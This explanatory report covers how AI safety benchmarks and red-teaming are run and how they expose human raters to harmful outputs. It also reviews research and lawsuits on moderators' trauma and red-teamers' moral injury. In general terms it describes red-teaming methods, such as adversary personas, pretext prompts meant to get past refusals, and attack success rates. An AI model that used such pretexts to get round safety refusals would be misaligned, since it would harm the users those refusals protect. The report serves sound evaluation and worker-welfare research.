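# Evaluating dangerous AI outputs without exposing human raters to harm

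## Why does testing a model for dangerous outputs put people at risk?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model produces harmful material, and how often. Such material includes encouragement to suicide, racial abuse, instructions for a weapon, and sexual images of children. The models at issue are generative, which means they produce text, images, sound or video in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers evaluate their models before release and again after changes, and regulators, academics and campaign groups run their own tests. Nobody can predict everything a generative model will produce, so the direct way to find out is to ask it for harmful material and look at the output.

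Testing a model for dangerous outputs puts people at risk because raters have to read or view the outputs and judge whether, and how badly, they are harmful. The job is close to that of a content moderator, who reviews what users post on a platform and decides whether it breaks the rules. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of crowdsourced safety work, treats the two as branches of one occupation. Unlike moderation, which deals with material someone else has already made, an evaluation creates new material, and this difference matters to the law as well as to the people involved.

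### From a policy to a percentage

*AILuminate* (2025) illustrates the whole sequence. It is a benchmark (a fixed test given to every model in the same form) from MLCommons, whose safety group brings together companies, researchers and civil-society experts. MLCommons began by writing a policy that sets out twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to defamation, and states for each what an answer may contain and what makes it unacceptable. The policy distinguishes between answers on the same topic. An answer may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. A character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank, but the chatbot may not urge its user to do so. An answer that demeans people fails if it targets a sensitive personal characteristic, but passes if it targets their profession.

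Suppliers then produced the prompts, 24,000 of them, half for developers to practise on and half, kept confidential, for grading. Some imitate a user who asks outright; others imitate one who knows a little about safety rules and offers a pretext. Software sends the prompts to the model and stores the answers, and a panel of language models marks each answer as violating the policy or not. The score is a plain proportion:

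$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{violating answers}}{\text{all answers}} \times 100\%$$

MLCommons reserves its top grade for models that score 0.1 percent or less.

Red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful outputs to find its weaknesses, follows much the same order, except that testers tailor their prompts to the model and change their approach as they learn what works. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, gives a hypothetical example. A social media service popular with children tests whether its new chatbot will produce content about eating disorders. The team agrees on a definition of that content, collects examples that do and don't meet it, invents some child users, writes prompts by hand and uses a language model to expand the set to 10,000. It then uses classifiers (programs that sort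 content into categories) to assess the chatbot's text and images. The result is an attack success rate, the proportion of prompts that produced the harmful content.

### Where people meet the material

Software does most of the judging in both examples, but people have to look at dangerous material at nearly every stage. Even the people who write the policy must have seen enough examples to know where to draw its lines.

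Writing or reading a test prompt can be unpleasant even without a model's answer. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) divides the red-teamer's task into three steps: taking on the persona of an adversary such as a harasser or a trafficker, inventing a plan that this person might follow, and evaluating the model's response. Some red-teamers first study real hate groups to learn how they talk. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), experienced safety workers checked prompts in 60 languages without seeing any model answers. The researchers still warned them about the content beforehand, capped each session at 40 prompts and about half an hour, and let them skip any item.

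The most obvious way raters are exposed to harmful material is by reading the model's answers, and there can be a lot to read. In the first phase of *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), 17 raters gave 47,408 harm ratings to 2,904 answers, or about 16 ratings per answer and 2,800 per person. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a single author labelled all 1,040 of the study's answers, after a pilot of 520. Raters usually have to read the prompt too, because an answer often makes no sense without it. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), raters scored only the safety of the answer but still read the request alongside it.

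Building an automated judge, a classifier or language model that labels outputs as harmful or not in place of a rater, also takes human labels. To train the AILuminate panel, MLCommons hired two companies whose staff labelled a sample of prompts and answers, with three raters per item and the majority deciding. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark that covers six Asian countries, followed a similar plan. Three raters with experience of the relevant country read each sampled answer with its prompt and image, decided whether it was safe and whether it was culturally appropriate, and graded any violation from 1 to 5. Their labels were then used to build and test the judge.

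When raters disagree, someone has to decide between them. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, two raters labelled each of 525 prompt-and-answer pairs. The 143 pairs on which they disagreed went to a further rater with red-teaming experience, who therefore saw only cases that others had found hard to label.

People also check the judge once it is running. For *DANGERLENS* (2026), one rater reviewed 700 items without seeing the judge's scores, and a second rater reviewed 100 of the same items. The same people can be involved at several of these stages. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a team of three experts reviewed the prompts, then the marking guides, then the answers.

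Exposure here means contact with harmful material, measured by how many items people see, how severe the items are, and how long and in how much detail people view them. The number of readings grows with each rater and each model version. If three raters read every answer to one 12,000-prompt AILuminate test, that would be 36,000 readings for a single model, and they would have to repeat them for the next version. Severity depends on the model and the testing method. A rater who reads a well-behaved model's answers sees mainly refusals, whereas a red-teamer tries to get past the refusals and, as Gillespie and colleagues point out, does the job well by finding worse and worse material.

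### Distress, liability and know-how

The most obvious risk is distress. Content moderators have reported lasting psychological symptoms, including post-traumatic stress disorder, and raters may see much the same kinds of material. Unlike moderators, red-teamers ask for the material and may have to think like an abuser to get it. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, describe testers as exposing themselves to harmful content that they help to create.

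Testing can also expose people to legal liability, because some material is a crime to make or possess whatever the purpose. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated material where the law covers it. Ofcom warned in 2024 that firms risked prosecution if they tested directly for CSAM, though the UK government has since moved to give testers a defence, as a minister explained in Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). A tester can face this risk without feeling distress or even looking at the image, because making or keeping the file can be an offence.

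Hazardous knowledge mainly endangers people other than the rater. A test may reveal a working method of misuse that the tester, or anyone who obtains the results, could apply. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists this risk separately from psychological harm. Raters must study such answers closely. For *SciHazard* (2026), experts graded answers to 173 high-risk scientific questions and spent an average of 1.47 hours on each, before further rounds of quality checks. Ahmad and colleagues expect raters to need more expertise as models improve. This adds to the risk, because the people best able to judge dangerous instructions are also among those best able to follow them. The remedies are vetting, access controls and secrecy, which have little in common with the remedies for distress and liability, the main concerns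 of what follows.

### Four ways to reduce exposure

Evaluators can protect raters by softening what they see, having machines find and judge the material, showing people only a sample, or measuring something other than the harmful output. Each method makes the evaluation somewhat less accurate, in a different way.

Softening keeps human raters but obscures some of what they see. When the social media company Snap hired outside hackers to red-team its image tools, the testing platform blurred explicit pictures until the tester chose to reveal them, according to Ofcom. Blurring works well if the outline of a picture is enough to decide the case. If the decision depends on a detail, such as the apparent age of a face, the rater must either guess or remove the blur and see the full image. Text is harder to soften, because a rater who has not read the words has little to judge. Softening also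 does nothing about liability, since the original file still exists.

When a machine replaces human raters, its accuracy is described by its sensitivity, the share of truly harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers to people who ask how to build a bomb, and 50 of the answers are harmful. An automated judge that flags 45 of those 50 has a sensitivity of 90 percent. If it leaves 855 of the 950 harmless answers unflagged, its specificity is also 90 percent. But it has flagged 95 harmless answers along with the 45 harmful ones, so an evaluator who simply counted the 140 flags would report that 14 percent of the answers were harmful, when the true rate is 5 percent.

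Evaluators can usually make the judge miss fewer violations by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, by adjusting how readily it flags answers. MLCommons tuned its panel to miss as few violating answers as possible and accepted a high rate of false alarms. Measuring either error rate requires human labels to compare with the judge's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which people and the judge label the same set of answers and the human label is treated as correct. Automation therefore greatly reduces the amount people must read, but they still have to read some answers. Gillespie and colleagues worry that employers will spend less on caring for the people who do this remaining work because fewer people will notice them.

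A rater who checks only the 140 answers flagged by the judge skips the other 860 out of 1,000, but almost all of those are harmless. The rater still reads 45 of the 50 harmful answers.

An audit sample is a small set of outputs that people read to check an automated judge. Choosing the sample at random reduces the harmful and harmless material they see in equal proportion, so it can miss rare harms. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 answers has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no harmful answers, and the raters then can't check whether the judge recognises them. Evaluators can include more answers that are likely to be harmful, but each rater then reads more harmful material.

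The last option is to measure a proxy, which stands in for the harm when people cannot or should not observe it directly. Refusals are a common choice because software can count them without anyone reading further. In the earlier bomb example, an evaluator might treat every answer that is not a refusal as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* describes a model that agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce. Under this measure, the answer would be counted as a dangerous failure, although the human rater correctly did not count it as one.

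The sauce recipe is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure, called the construct. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one well-known safety benchmark, the construct is a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. A refusal counter will always return the same total for the same answers, but that consistency does not guarantee validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, notes that a benchmark can reproduce a score faithfully while still missing part of its target. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) give another example in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* A 50% drop in a model's toxicity score does not show that users suffer half the harm, because nobody has established how the score relates to what happens to them.

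Unlike the other approaches, a proxy test can avoid producing the dangerous material at all. For instance, it can test abilities that a model would need to make an illegal image without ever asking for the image. Blurring, automated judging and sampling all begin after a model has produced the material, so they can protect the rater but still leave the organisation with a legal problem. However, this kind of proxy is hard to check. People can catch an automated judge's mistakes by rereading some of its verdicts, but the obvious way to check the proxy is to request the illegal image and see whether it appears.

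## What does reviewing harmful material do to content moderators?

Giving up some accuracy to protect raters is only worthwhile if looking at harmful material hurts people. Most of the evidence on this comes from content moderators, because so many people have done the job for so long. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence and Bifulco, 2023) cites an estimate that there were already more than 100,000 paid moderators worldwide in 2014. A moderator often has 10 to 30 seconds to decide on an item and may do this thousands of times in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). The items include spam, hate speech, graphic violence and sexual abuse.

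Moderators report a lot of distress, and some develop trauma symptoms that are clearly about things they saw at work. It is much less certain how many become ill, or how much of the distress comes from the material rather than from low pay, quotas and insecure contracts.

### When viewing counts as trauma

A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires a qualifying exposure and symptoms that follow it. Under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, the exposure must involve actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The symptoms fall into four groups: intrusion (unwanted memories or flashbacks), avoidance of reminders, negative changes in thinking and mood, and hyperarousal (being constantly on edge).

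A person can qualify for the diagnosis without having been present at a traumatic event. One way is through repeated or extreme exposure to the "aversive details" of such events, and the manual gives the example of police officers who repeatedly deal with details of child abuse. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) points out that exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures counts only if it is part of the person's work. Watching a video can therefore count for a moderator who reviews it but not for a user who comes across it in a feed.

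Some of what moderators see falls outside this definition. Racist abuse need not involve death, injury or sexual violence, so a moderator who becomes ill after years of reading it might have depression or anxiety but not, strictly, PTSD. The symptoms can still be much like those of PTSD. Spence and Bifulco quote a hate-speech moderator from an earlier study who had intrusive images of the material and noticed themselves scanning white men's tattoos for hate symbols.

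To diagnose PTSD, a trained interviewer establishes what the person was exposed to and whether their symptoms relate to it. Screening questionnaires are a much cruder method, in which people rate how often they have had each symptom lately and anyone whose total passes a cut-off counts as a probable case. Gauthier and colleagues used both methods on the same 19 moderators in the Seattle area. Five (26.3 percent) passed the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but only one (5.3 percent) met the criteria in an interview.

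False alarms may not explain the whole gap. The questionnaire covered any trauma, whereas the interviewers asked specifically about material from work. Of the 26 data labellers and technical-support workers in the study's comparison group, 17 reported a qualifying trauma on the questionnaire, but only one reported work material that might qualify. Some moderators above the cut-off may therefore have had real symptoms from something else, such as an assault or a car crash. The interview figure is also very imprecise, because one case in 19 is statistically compatible with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 26 percent.

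### How much distress do moderators report?

The first sizeable survey was *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, which Ruth Spence's group at Middlesex University published in 2024. The researchers recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to share the survey with colleagues. Of the 213 who started it, 188 completed the CORE-10, ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and other signs of distress in the past week. On that measure, 34.6 percent scored in the moderate-to-severe range and only 6.9 percent in the healthy range. Nearly half scored 13 or more (47.6 percent), a level associated with clinical depression. On a separate wellbeing scale, 27.4 percent scored low, compared with about 15 percent in community samples.

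People who answer an open, anonymous survey may not represent moderators in general, so Spence and DeMarco repeated theirs at a single international company that moderates for the entertainment industry. About 160 of its roughly 200 moderators took part. They were younger than the first group, mostly men, mostly in Asia, and had been in the job for less than two years on average, compared with more than four. Distress was lower but still common, with 24.4 percent scoring in the moderate-to-severe range and 33.8 percent scoring 13 or more. Low wellbeing was about as common as before, at 28.8 percent. Of these moderators, 76.9 percent had dealt with hate speech, 35.6 percent with humiliation, and 34.4 percent with child sexual abuse material. Only 28.7 percent saw something distressing every day, and 44 percent saw it less than once a month or never.

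Besides the Seattle group, Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators in countries including India and the Philippines, whom they reached through contractors of a major technology company. These moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material and reported about 13 intrusive memories from work in the previous two weeks. On the questionnaires, 25.9 percent scored above the cut-off for PTSD and 48.5 percent scored above the one for depression. More than two-thirds had moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach problems.

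The same paper also gives a PTSD figure of 47.8 percent for the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma, though at one point it wrongly describes this as about half the sample. The count of 90 is puzzling because 109 people in the sample had moderated material showing the physical or sexual abuse of children. At least 19 of them evidently didn't class this as a trauma on the form.

The highest scores come from Africa. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators, nearly all from Meta or TikTok, using the CORE-10, and interviewed 15 of them. Members of online moderator groups helped distribute the recruitment flyers. The average score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 at Spence and DeMarco's company. Fifty-five percent scored in the top two bands, which begin at about 20. The Middlesex percentages also include the "moderate" band,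 which starts at 15 on the standard scale, so comparing the percentages understates the gap.

Former Meta moderators did worst, with 78 percent in the top two bands. The paper gives 47 percent for TikTok moderators, but that is the rate for former moderators alone (16 of 34). Among current TikTok moderators, 14 of 44 scored that high, which brings the overall rate to 38 percent. The survey also can't show that Meta is the worse employer, because all the Meta moderators had left their jobs, while most of the TikTok moderators were still in theirs. The researchers recruited no current Meta moderators because they feared the company was watching them closely.

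Whether these scores are high depends on what is normal, and the papers disagree about that. Spence and DeMarco give an average CORE-10 score of 4.7 for the general population, from a sample of 535 adults, while Abdelkadir and colleagues give 9.9. The moderators at the entertainment company score more than twice as high for distress as the general population by the first figure, but barely higher by the second. The African average is far above both.

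The PTSD figures have a similar problem. Gauthier and colleagues compare a rate of about 26 percent, measured by questionnaire, with general-population rates of 0.2 to 8.4 percent, measured by structured diagnostic interviews. The Seattle interviews are a fairer comparison, and their rate of 5.3 percent is within the general-population range. The evidence for widespread distress and depressive symptoms is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for widespread PTSD.

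### Does the material cause the distress?

Both Middlesex surveys found more distress and secondary trauma among moderators with greater exposure to distressing material, as would be expected if the material causes harm. Secondary traumatic stress is trauma symptoms from witnessing other people's suffering, directly or in recordings. The Middlesex group measured it with its own 17-question scale, which also covers lasting changes in how people see the world. At the entertainment company, moderators who saw distressing material every day scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it less than monthly, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 8.3. They also scored 8.9 points higher on the secondary trauma scale, which runs from 17 to 85.

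In Spence and DeMarco's data, moderators who saw distressing material weekly or monthly scored almost exactly the same as those who rarely saw it, and only the daily group stood out. This looks more like a step than the steady rise suggested by their term, "dose-response effect". In Africa, Abdelkadir and colleagues found that distress rose by 0.9 points with each step on a seven-step scale of frequency, from rarely to many times a day. That makes about 5.4 points from bottom to top, if the steps are equal. It is reassuring that the effects are similar in size across such different samples.

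Wellbeing didn't vary with exposure in any of these three surveys, although Abdelkadir and colleagues say it did in the first. In the first Middlesex survey, better wellbeing was associated with having supportive colleagues and not feeling bad about taking breaks. The researchers suggest that the material may produce symptoms while the working day wears people down more generally.

Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between daily hours of distressing material and either PTSD or depression. They point out that hours varied little, probably because employers limit them; the most common answers were two hours in the international group and three in Seattle. In the international group, each extra daily hour was associated with a PTSD severity score 0.64 points higher, with a margin of error from −0.64 to 1.91, so the study neither shows an effect nor rules one out. The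 same analysis also adjusted for the number of intrusive memories people had and how upsetting they were. Because intrusive memories are a symptom of PTSD, this adjustment may have removed part of any effect of exposure.

In the first Middlesex survey, the effect of exposure stopped being statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about breaks. They concluded that support protects moderators, which may be true, but their analysis can't show it. They would have needed to test whether exposure did less harm to moderators with support than to those without. Another possible explanation is that the employers who show people the worst material every day are the ones who support them least. Guilt about breaks could also be a result of distress, as the researchers acknowledge.

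All these studies also rely on participants' own estimates of what they see. A moderator who is already anxious may remember more distressing items or count more items as distressing. Employers track the work closely enough to enforce quotas, so their records could provide an independent measure, but none of the four surveys used them.

#### Who answers, and who has left

Traumatised moderators may be especially keen to answer a survey about their health, which would inflate the figures. The figures could also be too low, since people with PTSD avoid reminders of their trauma and many moderators have signed non-disclosure agreements. In the first Middlesex survey, 25 people dropped out before finishing the distress questions, and nobody knows whether they were more distressed than the rest.

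The 80 percent response rate at the entertainment company makes this less of a worry there. However, the company's trust-and-safety staff passed on the survey link, and 31 percent of those who answered had at least some doubt that its wellbeing service was confidential. Some may not have felt free to be candid about their symptoms, even in an anonymous survey.

A survey of current staff also misses everyone who has already quit. One of the moderators Spence and Bifulco interviewed said turnover was highest among people who reviewed child sexual exploitation and terrorism. If the worst-affected people leave, a survey of those who remain will understate the harm the job does.

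Abdelkadir and colleagues did include people who had left. Former TikTok moderators averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10, compared with 17.2 for current ones, which they treat as evidence of lasting damage. Lasting damage could explain the gap, but so could the most distressed people leaving first. Unemployment matters too, since former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who hadn't. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same people over time. Of the four surveys, only the Seattle study did so, and only for three months.

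#### What else could explain it

Most of the surveys have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effects of moderation from those of any stressful, badly paid office job. The Seattle study compared moderators with other workers who had similar incomes, hours and education. Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe, though mild on average, and found a current mood disorder in three of the 19 moderators and none of the 26 other workers. Gauthier and colleagues report this as an eightfold difference in risk. But if three cases had fallen at random among those 45 people, all three would have been moderators about 7 percent of the time. Three months later, the groups still differed in interviewer-rated PTSD symptoms but no longer differed significantly in depression, mood disorders or physical symptoms.

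The choice of comparison group also affects the result. Customer support is itself stressful, and Spence and DeMarco found that half of the 89 moderators they asked who had moved from it said their wellbeing had improved. Moderators might look worse next to people in calmer jobs. Nobody assessed the Seattle moderators before they were hired, so it is impossible to tell whether their past illnesses came from the work. For example, eleven of the 19 had a history of major depression, compared with seven of the 26 other workers.

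The African interviews describe many other causes of distress. Recruiters had advertised jobs in "customer service" or "translation", and some people discovered the real work only after moving to another country for the job. Employers let work permits expire, which left moderators afraid of the police and unable to visit their families. Pay barely covered rent. Managers measured how much of the day each person spent active in the system, and one moderator described refreshing an empty queue to keep the figure up. Moderators in Spence and Bifulco's interviews also brought up quotas repeatedly, complaining that managers cared about the quotas and not about what people had to watch to meet them.

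Abdelkadir and colleagues conclude that these conditions contribute to the distress, which is very likely. Their survey can't measure by how much, because its statistical model doesn't include pay, permits or quotas. Their comparison with other regions has a similar weakness. They found an 11-point gap between the African moderators and those at Spence and DeMarco's company, but most of the African group were former moderators, while the company's were all current staff. The gap shrinks to 6.5 points if only the current TikTok moderators are counted. The African group also saw distressing material much more often, with about two-thirds seeing it several times a day.

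The best evidence that the material itself does harm is the content of moderators' symptoms. Other stresses, such as an expired permit, can make someone anxious or depressed, but they can't cause flashbacks to child abuse. Spence and Bifulco interviewed 11 moderators from eight countries who had reviewed child sexual abuse material. Some had intrusive thoughts of it during sex with their partners or when they were near children, and a couple had begun to avoid children. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona with no psychiatric history who developed PTSD after five years as a moderator. She had daily panic attacks, saw images of what she had reviewed, feared for her son's safety and avoided being with him. Therapy and medication helped only partly.

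Cases like these make it very hard to argue that working conditions are the whole explanation, but they can't show how common the illness is, and they don't rule out that bad conditions make it more likely or harder to recover from. At the entertainment company, 16 of the 46 moderators who saw distressing material daily still had healthy or low distress scores.

### Desensitisation

Many moderators stop reacting to what they see. Among Spence and Bifulco's interviewees, this tended to happen over the first few months, as people learned to analyse an image without thinking about the child in it. One treated the material like a television series, and another said that colleagues "transform into robots". The change was rarely complete. One moderator who had adjusted to most things still couldn't bear bestiality because they had a dog at home. Some people found text harder than images.

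Emotional numbness is one of the negative changes in mood that are symptoms of PTSD, and Spence and Bifulco classify desensitisation among these changes. Desensitisation may also be partly a successful adaptation, and an employer could easily see it only that way. It worried some of the moderators, and a couple of them wondered whether being able to do the work meant something was wrong with them.

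Numbness may persist outside work. Moderators in the same study described feeling cut off from friends and family, losing trust in people and taking less joy in life. Among the African moderators, one said that seeing extreme things "becomes normal to you", another described recurring, unwanted thoughts of doing such things, and a third had come to find footage of car crashes funny because it no longer seemed real. Some felt worse after they left, when they returned to ordinary life without the detachment that had helped them do the job.

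Some moderators can't detach. One of Spence and Bifulco's interviewees watched more than the job required, feeling a duty to see a child's suffering to the end so that the child would not, in some sense, be alone. The researchers suggest that moderation could also cause moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own moral beliefs. None of the four surveys measured moral injury.

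Desensitisation makes low distress scores hard to interpret. Several of the 11 interviewees first said that the work didn't affect them, but every one of them gave examples of past or present difficulties when the interviewers asked further. A questionnaire doesn't include this kind of follow-up. The first Middlesex survey found no relation between time in the job and distress, which could mean that moderators adapt, that they become numb, or that the worst affected leave. Among moderators in Africa, longer service was associated with lower wellbeing, but not with significantly higher distress.

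### What the court cases add

Lawsuits have produced medical examinations of large numbers of moderators, which surveys do not include. But the moderators examined were those who chose to sue, and both sides have money at stake.

In a May 2020 settlement, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators who had developed PTSD on the job, according to a report in The Verge that Spence and Bifulco cite. The settlement doesn't establish what made the moderators ill, because the case ended before a court decided that. In a later case, a Spanish court found that a moderator's mental health condition was due to work, as Spence and DeMarco note.

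The most striking medical evidence comes from Kenya, where an outsourcing company called Sama moderated Facebook for much of Africa. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. A larger group sued in March 2023, after Sama announced it would close its Nairobi moderation centre. The group has 185 members and is seeking $1.6 billion in compensation, according to Africanews' *Kenyan Facebook moderators accuse Meta of not negotiating sincerely* (2023). Some members said they had watched horrific material for eight hours a day for about $414 a month. Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices.

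Abdelkadir and colleagues quote a December 2024 Guardian article, which reported that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. If all of them are among the 185 claimants, at least three-quarters of the claimants have the disorder, compared with one in 19 of the Seattle moderators.

The two groups had very different jobs. The Seattle moderators spent under five hours a day on distressing material, and most earned at least $90,000 a year. The Kenyan moderators had also lost their jobs, and people who are ill have more reason to join a lawsuit over illness. The diagnoses are strong evidence that many of these people became seriously unwell, but they don't show how common illness is among moderators in general, or separate the effect of the videos from the effects of pay, hours and dismissals.

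The claims also cover human trafficking, unfair dismissal and union-busting, so the moderators could win without the court deciding what the material did to their health.

Progress has been slow. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023, and Meta spent much of the following year arguing that Kenyan courts had no power to hear the cases. It lost that appeal in September 2024 (ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). Rulings in both cases were due on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them without setting a new date (Capital FM, *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners*, 2026), which also delayed progress towards a trial. Another 30 former moderators have brought a separate claim for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human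 rights organisation, was calling for compensation for the workers and an investigation of the companies (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

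## Are red-teamers and AI data labellers harmed in the same way?

Red-teamers and data labellers see much of the same material as content moderators, so some of them probably develop the same symptoms. Red-teamers may also suffer from having prompted the AI to produce the material. Nobody knows how often either happens, because there is much less evidence than there is for moderators. Researchers have surveyed hundreds of moderators, while the main study of people who do safety work on AI includes nine red-teamers.

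### Interactional labour

Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teamers face an extra risk because they do "interactional labor", the repeated cycle of playing a malicious user, talking the model into producing something harmful and recording the result. This work can cause moral injury, or lasting guilt and shame over one's own actions, on top of the distress of looking at the results.

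One worry is that red-teamers will judge themselves by how good they are at the job. Gillespie and colleagues quote a motto that one of them suggested: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Another worry is that playing a role will affect red-teamers outside work. Pendse and colleagues cite actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and began to have similar symptoms in daily life. Actors are a good comparison because they also pretend for a living and hurt nobody, though these actors played patients and red-teamers often play people who cause suffering.

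### Soldiers, slaughterhouse workers and virtual shocks

Much of the evidence that doing harm is worse than seeing it comes from research on war. Pendse and colleagues cite studies in which American veterans who had killed had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers adjusted for the veterans' exposure to violence. *Treatment for Moral Injury* describes killing as similarly linked to guilt, alcohol abuse and suicide attempts.

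These findings support the idea that people's own actions can hurt them beyond what they witness. They are a poor guide to the size of the effect in red-teaming, because producing a paragraph or a picture is very different from killing a person. Even among soldiers, moral injury may be uncommon. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, found that of 504 people who reported a morally challenging situation on deployment, only eight (1.6 percent) scored above the cut-off for moral injury. The examples quoted in the study mostly involve being unable to help someone, so the rate may be higher among people who have killed.

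The slaughterhouse comparison is weaker. *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment*, a review of 14 studies, reports lower wellbeing among slaughterhouse workers than among comparison groups. Some workers in South Africa described shock, guilt and shame after their first kill. But a comparison with 44 other occupations found only a small difference. Slaughterhouse work is also dirty, dangerous and low in status, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the killing. It also differs from red-teaming because, as in war, the victims are real.

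The closest analogy is the experiment in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006). Slater, Antley and colleagues asked people to give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered a memory question wrongly. Unlike participants in Milgram's original 1960s experiment, who believed they were shocking a real person, these participants knew they weren't, but they still became physically stressed. Six of the 23 who could see and hear the woman stopped before the end, according to a later review, *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*.

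The experiment makes it plausible that a red-teamer could be upset by harming an imaginary victim. However, the virtual woman complained and demanded to be released, while a chatbot that agrees to write racist abuse gives no sign of being hurt. Stress during an experiment is very different from moral injury, which is lasting by definition. Pendse and colleagues describe the participants' reactions as "extended states of distress", a stronger claim than this kind of evidence supports.

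Whether an act leads to moral injury may depend on how people explain it to themselves. *Healthcare Workers and COVID-19-Related Moral Injury* describes a model, based on research with soldiers, in which the people at risk blame something permanent in their own character. They feel ashamed and withdraw from others, who might have offered a kinder explanation. Red-teamers already have a kinder explanation, since they do the work to protect users. But many have signed non-disclosure agreements, which could isolate them much as withdrawal does. Pendse and colleagues suggest that these agreements may cover the flaws red-teamers find but not how they felt while finding them, so red-teamers from different companies could still meet to talk about those feelings.

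### What red-teamers report

The most direct evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 safety workers and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. Nine survey respondents did red-teaming, but only four did nothing else. Of the seven red-teamers interviewed, only one did no moderating or labelling. This overlap makes it hard to tell which part of the job caused a problem.

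The interviews support the idea of moral injury. One red-teamer had to immerse themselves in white supremacist blogs and bring the language back to their team. The researchers report that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves, though they don't say how many felt this way. Another red-teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have come up with them. This suggests that the distress comes partly from writing the prompts, not only from reading the answers.

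The survey results are less alarming. Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare across all 67 workers, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale, and average sleep quality was between fair and good. Zhang and colleagues don't give separate figures for red-teamers on these questions. The red-teamers also spent a median of only 15 hours a week with the material, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40. Several red-teamers worried that their workload would grow. If red-teaming becomes a full-time job for more people, the 2023 survey may understate the risk.

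In a later stage of the study, 14 workers voted on whether each of 11 problems matched their experience. Moral injury was among the three with the least agreement. This is weak evidence against the theory because only one participant described themselves as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer. The others were mainly moderators, content designers and data annotators. The result may mean moral injury is less of a problem in those jobs, as the theory would predict.

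Pendse and colleagues cite this study and press reports as evidence that red-teamers are "currently experiencing traumatic distress". That claim is too strong for a study that didn't measure PTSD and included so few red-teamers. They also say that 93.1 percent of moderators in the first Middlesex survey had moderate to severe distress, but that figure is the share outside the healthy range.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Most of the interviewees' employers offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee felt guilty about contributing to colleagues' mental harm. Harming colleagues may be a more realistic source of moral injury than harming the imaginary victim of a prompt, because the colleagues are real people who have to look at the output.

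Moral injury can also come from failing to prevent harm. During a test, one red-teamer's boss hinted that the red-teamer should let the company's defenders win to avoid trouble later. Someone who has endured unpleasant material to fix a model might find the experience much harder to bear if the company doesn't want to hear about the flaws. Ren and colleagues didn't investigate this possibility.

The burden wasn't evenly shared, either. One woman said women had gradually taken over all her team's testing for AI-generated pornography. Before resigning, a male colleague had said the material affected his sex life, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. Only two of the 17 interviewees were women, so her account may not be typical.

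### Testing for insults about oneself

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured participants' mood before and after red-teaming. The 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, and many Koreans look down on these universities. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot such as ChatGPT to produce harmful stereotypes about people like them. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful.

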